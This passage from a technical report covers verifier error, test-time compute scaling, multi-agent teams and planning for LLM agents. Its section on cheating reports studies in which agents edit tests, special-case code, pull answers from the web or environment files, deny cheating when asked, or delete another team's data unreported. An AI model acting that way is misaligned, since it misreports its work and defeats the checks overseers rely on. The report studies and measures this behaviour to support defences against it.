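If an agent solves a task once in fifty attempts, a verifier that accepts a tenth of the wrong answers will accept more wrong answers than correct ones. For 95% of the accepted answers to be correct, the verifier could accept only about one in a thousand of the wrong answers.

False rejections do less harm than false acceptances. If $f$ is zero, accepted answers are always right, and a verifier that rejects half of the right answers only doubles the average number of draws. False rejections also lower accuracy when $f$ is above zero. With $p = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$, rejecting half of the right answers lowers accuracy from 71% to 56%.

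Stroebl and colleagues found this limit in practice. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined which programs were correct. Several weaker models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited draws. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. The formula predicts this even if every model's wrong programs pass at the same rate, because a weaker model produces more wrong programs for each correct one. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the problems less well.

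The formula describes one task at a time, but a real set of tasks mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose one task has $p = 0.8$ and another has $p = 0.02$, again with $t = 1$ and $f = 0.1$. If the agent makes one attempt at each, about 87% of its accepted answers are right, because most of them belong to the easy task. If it keeps trying until it has an accepted answer to both, only 57% are right. This raises the expected share of tasks solved from 41% to 57%, but it also raises the share given wrong answers from 6% to 43%. Unlimited attempts are therefore worse than one attempt if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.44 times the benefit of a right one.

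Stroebl and colleagues ran the same comparison with real programs. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though they counted computation as free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to attempt the problems at all. For some models, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the researchers could not explain why. The study used tests written by people. An agent that writes its own tests may have a larger $f$, because the same misunderstanding can get into both the program and the tests.

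### Choosing the highest score

An agent can generate a fixed number of answers and choose the one with the highest score, instead of stopping at the first accepted answer. Generating more answers can make the chosen one worse, an effect called over-optimization. This happens because a grader's score reflects an answer's quality plus some error, and the highest of many scores is likely to include a large error in the answer's favour.

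Suppose a grader gives right answers a score of 8 and most wrong ones a 5, but about one answer in a thousand is a wrong one that it mistakenly gives a 10. If an agent generates ten answers and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of them is a wrong answer scored 10 is about 1%, so the agent will nearly always choose a right answer if there is one. With the same grader and a thousand answers, the agent has a 63% chance of choosing a wrong answer that scored 10, and with five thousand the chance is over 99%.

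The damage depends on how extreme the errors are. If they are small and evenly spread, more samples can keep improving the result, though less than they improve the scores. Rare, large errors are more dangerous, and a small trial may not reveal them. Earlier research on reward models, which Stroebl and colleagues cite, found that optimizing against a learned score can lower true performance.

Song and colleagues saw a related effect when they had models compare answers in a knockout tournament. The improvement from each round generally shrank, which they attribute to surviving answers being more likely to have benefited from the judge's errors. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) also found imperfect selection, with agents often failing to pick the right one of their own attempts.

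### How often agents cheat

The wrong answers discussed so far passed by accident. An agent that can see how its work is checked may also try to pass the check without solving the task, which is a form of reward hacking. On an ordinary benchmark, such a pass looks the same as one earned by solving the task.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) shows the difference between passing tests and following instructions by giving agents tasks that they cannot pass honestly. The researchers took programming problems from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and had a model change the tests so that they contradicted the instructions. In the shop example, the instructions might ask for free shipping on a 50-euro order while a test requires a charge of 4.95 euros. In the "one-off" version, a single expected result is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible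 results for the same input. The prompt tells the agent to follow the instructions, to stop if a test is faulty and not to edit the tests, so any pass means that the agent broke the rules.

For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any changed test that the original correct fix or an empty edit passed. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some models mainly edited the tests, while others wrote code that reacted to the tests instead of solving the problem. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, which are shorter and self-contained. The agents also had fewer tools on those problems, so length may not fully explain the lower rate. These rates don't carry over to ordinary work, where an agent can succeed honestly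 and may have less reason to cheat.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that did have honest solutions, using three prompts, and audited all 1,518 runs for cheating. With the basic prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. In the other passing runs, they found the answer online or in the test environment's files. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Earlier audits had suggested that the problem was small. For example, NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, though that is a share of all runs, including failed ones.

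The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). An agent's own account of its work is therefore a poor substitute for inspecting its trajectory.

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another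 team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The estimates are rough because there were only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

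### Hiding tests and offering a way out

The simplest protection against cheating is to hide the grading tests from the agent. In the SWE-bench experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks because agents lost information they could have used honestly. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores. This limited cheating well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but less well for models that cheated in other ways.

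An agent also learns something about a hidden test each time it finds out whether it passed. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and keeping a second set for a single final check.

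Clearer instructions greatly reduce cheating in some models. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. In Kouremetis's tests, explicit prohibitions and a warning of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more often with the prompt than without it. Agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the test environment.

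Letting agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person to review was more effective. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original tasks dropped slightly, and somebody has to deal with the flags.

### Combining verifiers

Another approach is to accept an answer only if several verifiers do. If two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of wrong answers pass both. For a task with a 2% solve rate, adding the second verifier raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17% to 67%, provided both verifiers accept all correct answers.

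Independent verifiers are hard to get. If the second verifier accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepted, 5% of wrong answers get through and accuracy reaches only 29%. Two copies of one model with similar prompts may well miss the same errors. A test suite and a judge that reads the code are more likely to make different mistakes, and so are tests written by somebody who has not seen the program.

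Combining grading methods can help a little even when the same model does all the grading. In the mathematics experiments by Song and colleagues, each of the three grading methods alone improved the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model by 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three improved it by 3.7 points. This takes three gradings per answer instead of one and leaves fewer answers to choose from.

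A formal proof gives more assurance than another opinion because it rules out accepting code that violates the specification. The effort is easiest to justify for small, critical parts of a program, such as a payment calculation. People can then focus on reading the specification, which is often much shorter than the code and the proof, and rely on tests for the rest of the program.

### Auditing accepted work

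An automatic verifier cannot detect its own false acceptances, so someone has to check a sample of the work it passed. If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 error-free answers. The sample must include work that nothing has flagged as suspicious, because an audit of flagged work alone will reveal only false alarms.

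Models can help read trajectories for signs of cheating, but they miss many cases. When Zhong and colleagues gave models trajectories in which an agent had definitely cheated, the models detected 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench ones. In its own audit, NIST ran a model-based search and had people confirm every case it reported. Human confirmation guards against false accusations, but NIST warns that the search may have missed some cheating.

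Evaluators can also plant known shortcuts in a task and record automatically whether an agent takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of command-line tasks, because human inspection and LLM judges can both be unreliable. The method reliably counts how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but agents may also find others.

When agents work in teams, catching a cheat after others have seen it may be too late to stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of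 agents still cheated. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Developers therefore have reason to check each submission before other agents can see it, and to keep rejected cheats out of the shared record.

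## Spending more computation: longer runs and more attempts

Extra test-time compute can go into one longer run (serial scaling) or into several independent attempts (parallel scaling). Serial scaling includes longer written reasoning, more tool calls and repeated submissions of an answer. A longer run builds on what the agent has already found, but it also keeps the agent's mistakes in the context. An independent attempt starts without those findings or mistakes, and several attempts can run at the same time.

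### Pass@k

If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.2$, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. A benchmark's average score can't be used as $p$ in this formula, because $p$ differs between tasks. Suppose an agent averages 20% because it solves half of the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Ten attempts then solve 99% of the first half and none of the second, so pass@10 is 50%. For a given average, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard.

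Very hard tasks also make the curve for a whole benchmark rise slowly. If $p$ is 0.002, the chance that at least one of 250 attempts succeeds is only 39%.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make $n$ attempts at a task, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@5 is 78%. The simpler formula, with 0.2 as the success rate, gives 67% and underestimates pass@k on average.

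Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. It is the score the agent would get if a perfect verifier chose among its attempts.

### Voting, selecting and merging

Without a perfect verifier, an agent needs another way to get one answer from many attempts. In a majority vote, a program counts the final answers and returns the most common one. This works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question where each attempt has probability $p = 0.6$ of being right, a vote among nine attempts is right 73% of the time. With $p = 0.4$, it is right only 27% of the time, and adding more attempts makes it worse. Voting also needs short answers that a program can match, so it can't be used for reports.

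Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ attempts, but false acceptances limit how much it can help. When no other verifier is available, the score may be the agent's own stated confidence. A third method gives the attempts to a model that writes a new answer from them. This answer can combine correct parts of several attempts, so it can be right even if every attempt was wrong.

### From repeated sampling to reasoning models

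*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that repeated attempts alone can greatly increase the share of problems a model solves. On SWE-bench Lite, an open-weight DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The share of problems solved at least once often rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On mathematical problems with no automatic check, selecting answers by majority vote or reward model stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, although correct answers kept appearing among the samples.

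Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. For a question $q$ with correct answer $y^*(q)$ and a budget of $N$, the compute-optimal strategy is

$$\theta^*(q,N) = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \Pr\big[\,y = y^*(q)\,\big], \qquad y \sim \text{Target}(\theta, N, q).$$

Here $\theta$ is a way of spending the budget, such as four chains of four revisions each, and Target is the distribution of answers it produces. Nobody can compute the best $\theta$ for a new question, so the researchers sorted math problems into five levels of difficulty and used the $\theta$ that had worked best at each level. Easy problems did best with sequential revisions, and harder ones with a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing $\theta$ by difficulty matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter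 of the computation.

They also compared a small model given extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger. The small model could outperform the larger one on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, using the computation to train a larger model worked better.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, moved much of the extra computation into the reasoning behind a single answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, and its accuracy rose with the time it spent reasoning. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74% with one attempt. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

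Developers can also force a model to keep reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues kept their model from stopping and added the word "Wait", which raised its accuracy on the same competition from 50% to 57%.

### The AI Security Institute study

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the largest comparison of compute budgets for agents. The researchers tested six models on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. The models were three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model ran every task ten times, five of them with feedback on its submissions. The researchers also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

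The runs had three features that evaluations often leave out. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it received a prompt to refine the answer or try a different approach. Without feedback, it learned only that its answer had been saved. With oracle feedback, it learned whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, what it scored, and a fully correct answer ended the run. A separate model stopped the run if the same answer was submitted three times in a row.

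The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over the models. The first is the gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the level tested. The other two are the gains from the first submission to the best result after resubmitting.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Larger budget | Resubmitting, no feedback | Resubmitting, oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
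| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16M | 30M | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 |

The usual budgets for mathematics and expert questions are far too small to show what these models can do. However, results varied widely between models, with a spread of 10 to 11 points on both benchmarks, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget already allows several submissions, so most of the gain from resubmitting comes before the extra tokens are used. In cybersecurity, all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million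 tokens.

Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Models kept finding new correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam for 12 or 13 submissions, while 90% of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench came within the first three. Most failed runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating itself, before it had used all its tokens.

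McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. The ten short runs did much better on Humanity's Last Exam (60.6% against 41.7%) and HealthBench (78.4% against 50.1%). The gain was 6.3 points on TerminalBench and 2.8 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On these three benchmarks, splitting the budget helped only near the top of the tested range, because an agent that has to read files and run programs needs a long enough run to make progress. The budget was only an upper limit, and single runs on Humanity's Last Exam usually stopped early, so the ten short runs probably used more tokens.

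Newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. With only six models, this is a rough trend, but it fits the rest of the study. Newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, and on every benchmark except HealthBench they solved the tasks within their reach more consistently, which leaves less to gain from extra runs. Savings in tokens were less regular.

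### General AgentBench

Li and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in February 2026. Their benchmark, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and the agent is given the tools for all of them at once. Whenever the agent tried to finish before its context reached a set length, the scaffold prompted it to continue. The set lengths ranged from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens for most tasks and up to 192,000 for reasoning. For each length, they ran the agent again from the beginning and scored its final answer.

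Across five models and four kinds of task, the longest runs scored lower than at least one shorter setting in 17 of 20 cases, and lower than the shortest setting in eight. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B rose from 5.1% at 64,000 tokens to 20.1% at 112,000, then slipped to 18.1% in longer runs. On tool-use tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9% to 30.3%. Some of these drops are due to chance, since an agent may take a different path each time it starts again. But individual tasks also went from solved to unsolved as the context grew, and the researchers think the accumulated history interfered with reasoning that had been sound.

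Running four attempts in parallel raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by about half, but agents often submitted a wrong one. On search tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 26.6% with one attempt, and at least one of four attempts was correct on 38.2% of tasks (pass@4). Choosing the final answer by majority vote scored 34.6%, and comparing attempts in pairs scored 32.7%. Qwen3-Next scored 18.6% with a single attempt but only 15.3% when it judged its own four attempts. GPT-5 was an even poorer judge of other models' search results.

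The extra attempts still helped on search tasks, where majority voting achieved between 29% and 69% of the gain that a perfect verifier would have given, depending on the model.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from what counts as success. Suppose an agent finds the right answer at step 40 and abandons it at step 60. General AgentBench counts that run as a failure, but the AI Security Institute counts it as solved because it credits any correct submission, even if the model never learned which answer was right. The Institute's success curves therefore cannot fall as the budget grows.

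When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, most solve rates dropped. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then made them worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept the correct answers they found. But the results on long and parallel runs stayed the same, so the scoring method can't be the whole explanation.

The institute also tested newer and stronger models than Li and colleagues, whose scaling experiments used five models, mostly open-weight ones from 2025. The institute's two oldest models stopped improving earliest on FrontierMath. Forcing an agent to continue also affects the results, because an agent that has already finished can only repeat itself or make its work worse. The institute's prompts encouraged further attempts too, but its runs ended when the model had found a correct answer and identified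 it as correct, or had no new answers to try.

Compaction probably explains less. When Li and colleagues summarized the history before each turn, Qwen3-235B's coding score rose from 12.1% to 24.1% but still fell to 17.8% afterward. Advice from GPT-5 raised the scores but did not prevent the decline.

The budgets are closer than they look, because the institute counts every token a model processes over a run, while General AgentBench measures the current length of the context. An agent that makes 100 calls while its context grows evenly from zero to 128,000 tokens processes about 6.4 million input tokens in total.

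The institute's figures are therefore the better guide when tests or a proof checker can identify a correct answer. They are too optimistic for an agent that must choose which answer to submit without such checks. The General AgentBench figures are closer for that case, though they may be too pessimistic for current models.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. One question describes an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability and asks how many fruits there are. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often the probability distracted them. OpenAI's o-series models resisted such distractions, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to solve that puzzle instead.

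In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. When they reasoned longer, some gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to plausible but weaker predictors such as sleep. Showing them worked examples largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many constraints, long reasoning made all the models lose track.

The researchers compared longer and shorter reasoning on the same questions, so the effect is not simply due to harder questions taking longer. They chose tasks to expose failures, so the results show that the effect exists but give little evidence of how common it is. But the fruit question resembles an agent's situation, because a long trajectory is full of file listings and search results that are irrelevant to the task, and each extra step adds more.

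### Merging whole trajectories

Final answers leave out most of what an agent learned. One attempt may have found a document that rules out another attempt's answer, but a vote over final answers doesn't take that document into account. Eight full trajectories are too long for one context window. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses another agent, AggAgent, to combine the attempts. It first reads the eight final answers to see where they disagree. It then searches individual trajectories for keywords, reads the relevant steps and writes a new answer.

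They tested it on six benchmarks with three models. These are the scores for the smallest, GLM-4.7-Flash, with eight attempts per question:

| Method | BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | Humanity's Last Exam | ResearchRubrics (reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 27.4 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.7 | 26.5 | – |
| Highest stated confidence | 51.3 | 31.0 | 37.7 |
| Merging final answers | 53.3 | 32.9 | 36.8 |
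| Merging summaries of attempts | 55.3 | 34.8 | 31.7 |
| AggAgent | 56.0 | 37.4 | 45.3 |
| Any of the eight correct (pass@8) | 59 | 51 | – |

On BrowseComp, where answers are hard to find but fairly easy to confirm, AggAgent recovered about 90% of the possible gain. Using the model's stated confidence to choose an answer still recovered three quarters. On Humanity's Last Exam, AggAgent recovered only about half, which suggests that the model often failed to recognize a correct answer among its attempts.

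The advantage is clearest for reports, where each attempt may cover something the others missed. A version that picked one report instead of writing a new one did much worse. Summaries lowered scores here because they dropped detail. AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, compared with 41% for summarizing them all. Each benchmark sample had only 100 to 155 questions, and model judges graded the answers, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

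Merging can also be repeated. In *PaCoRe*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in rounds. Each round runs many attempts in parallel, condenses their findings into short messages and passes these to the next round. The total computation can reach millions of tokens without any single call exceeding the context window.

### Teams that share notes

Independent attempts repeat each other's mistakes because no agent knows what the others have tried. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared forum where they could post results at any time. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, on 12 tasks such as speeding up graphics-card programs and formalizing a mathematical proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer identified the best result.

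Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Their scores were 27% higher on average. The largest gain was on the proof, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best independent agent scored 19.0. A single team of 100 scored 8% to 30% lower than ten teams of ten on the four tasks where the researchers tried it.

A simple model explains why the middle option wins. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ samples is

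$$\mu + \sigma a_N, \qquad a_N \approx \sqrt{2\ln N} \text{ for large } N,$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with 8.5. The expected best of 100 agents is then $52.1 + 2.51 \times 11.8 \approx 82$, and the expected best of ten teams is $79.0 + 1.54 \times 8.5 \approx 92$. Teams give up some of the benefit of drawing many samples but start from a much higher average. One big team is a single sample, so $a_1$ is zero and only its average counts.

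The model correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It does badly where many attempts fail outright or hit a maximum score. Each task had only 10 or 11 teams, and only one to five runs for each larger team size, so the best team size is uncertain.

The forum posts show why sharing helps and why it stops helping. Agents marked reports with tags such as WIN and FAIL, and in one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. In a large team, this copying leads everyone to the same solution. Putting one agent in charge of assigning work made results worse on the three tasks Wang and colleagues highlight, because the other agents had to wait for it and could not read each other's findings.

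Extra computation helped more when it went to a second agent than when it extended a single agent's run. On the network task, going from 6 to 12 hours with one agent raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents sharing notes for 6 hours gained 5.4 points.

Researchers at Stanford found that the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems comes largely from using more compute, with some important exceptions, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Wang and colleagues gave both sides the same number of agents for the same time, so extra compute does not explain their result. But all their tasks had an automatic scorer, and they note that choosing the best team without one would be a separate problem.

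### What a point of accuracy costs

The number of extra tokens needed to solve one more problem varies enormously between benchmarks. In the AI Security Institute study, raising the FrontierMath budget by 9 million tokens per run let agents solve another 11.7% of the problems. That is at most 77 million tokens for each additional solution, and less in practice because many runs stopped early. The same calculation gives upper limits of 42 million on Humanity's Last Exam, about 210 million on TerminalBench and over 5 billion on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 costs $1.25 per million input tokens and more for output tokens. At the input price, 77 million tokens would cost about $96, or about $10 if the provider had cached all of them from earlier calls.

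The cost of parallel attempts is more predictable, because four attempts cost about four times as much as one. Li and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3.2 cost $97 for one attempt at every search task and $369 in the parallel experiment. The majority vote gained 7.9 points, so each additional point cost about $34, compared with less than $4 per point for the first attempt.

Using a stronger model may cost less than making more attempts with a weaker one. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a reliable verifier shows when to stop, the expected cost of a solution is $c/p$. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt, and a strong one costs $5 and succeeds half the time. A solution from the strong model then costs $10 on average, so the cheap model costs less per solution only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. An unreliable verifier strengthens the case for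 the strong model, because the cheap one produces more wrong answers that the verifier could accept.

Wang and colleagues compared their Qwen teams with single agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on eight tasks. With a budget equal to the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the teams won on four of the tasks. On the proof task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one team, but eight teams scored 52.0, while five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which cost the same in total, scored 47.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were high but varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. Wang and colleagues priced Qwen by computer time and GPT-5.6 Sol by its token price, which presumably includes OpenAI's profit margin.

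In the AggAgent experiments, eight merged attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion weights, averaged 47.9 across the six benchmarks, while one attempt by MiniMax-M2.5, which has 229 billion, averaged 44.0. The merged attempts cost about as much as 8.5 single GLM attempts, so they were cheaper only if one MiniMax attempt cost more than that.

A developer rarely knows $p$ for a particular task in advance, but failed attempts help estimate it. In the earlier benchmark, half the tasks have $p = 0.4$ and the other half are impossible for the agent. If the agent has failed a task ten times, the probability that the task is impossible for it is over 99%, and the money for an eleventh attempt is better spent on a stronger model.

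## Planning tasks that take many steps

A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead from the current situation to a goal. An agent can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan or made a mistake while carrying out a good one. Mistakes in carrying out a plan become hard to avoid in long tasks, even if each step is easy.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The chance that all $n$ steps succeed is $p^n$, and it falls to a chosen level $s$ after

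$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With 99% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. With 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. Gains that look negligible on short tests can therefore bring much longer tasks within reach, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

Voting on each step has a similar effect. If the agent makes three independent attempts at a step and follows the majority, the step succeeds with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. This raises a 99% success rate per step to 99.97%, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing about 2,300 steps, using three times the computation. A majority vote over three whole attempts at the 69-step task would leave the chance of success at 50%.

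### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Real agents don't fit these assumptions. The agent that overlooked the shop's invoice read the failed test and fixed its mistake, so one error did not ruin the task. If an agent repairs 90% of its errors in time, an error rate of 1% has the same effect as one of 0.1%, and the agent can take about 690 steps instead of 69 with the same chance of success. But it can repair an error only if something reveals the error and it can still be undone.

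Other departures from the assumptions make long tasks harder. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models almost always got the first total right. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that failure rate would have taken 69 turns.

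To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written themselves, some of them wrong. The more errors these answers contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the earlier answers were correct, but also got worse when some were wrong. The researchers suspect that training a model to produce the likeliest continuation makes it follow errors with more errors. Qwen3 reasoning models were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

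Agents on more realistic tasks may have the same problem. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them looked similar, for example because an agent kept rewording a search that had already failed. This estimate is subjective because it is often unclear whether a step was wrong.

In the running-total task, a majority vote at each turn helped only a little, perhaps because every vote was based on the same faulty record. Removing old turns from the context helped much more, though this works only if the agent no longer needs them. Written reasoning also made a large difference. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even seven numbers in one response. Using it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432.

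### Revising a written plan

An agent can write a plan and update it as it works. At each step, the model receives the task, the current plan and the latest result, and returns a revised plan and the next action. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) describes several versions. In HIPLAN, one part of the system sets milestones and another works out how to reach them. ADaPT tries to carry out each step directly and breaks the step into smaller ones only if that attempt fails.

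Revision works only if the results show that the plan has gone wrong. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 327 retail tasks, such as finding out the status of a refund. The agent had to search among 1,665 tools for the ones it needed, and each task required at least five different tool calls. GPT-5.4 solved 52% of the tasks, and most of the ten models solved fewer than two thirds.

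The researchers then blocked some of the tools but always left at least one route to solving the task. GPT-5.4's score fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11% when that route was the longest one. Agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without an error message. In one example, a tool that should return a refund's status returns the word "tuna", and an agent that doesn't question this answer has no reason to change its plan.

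### Searching through possible actions

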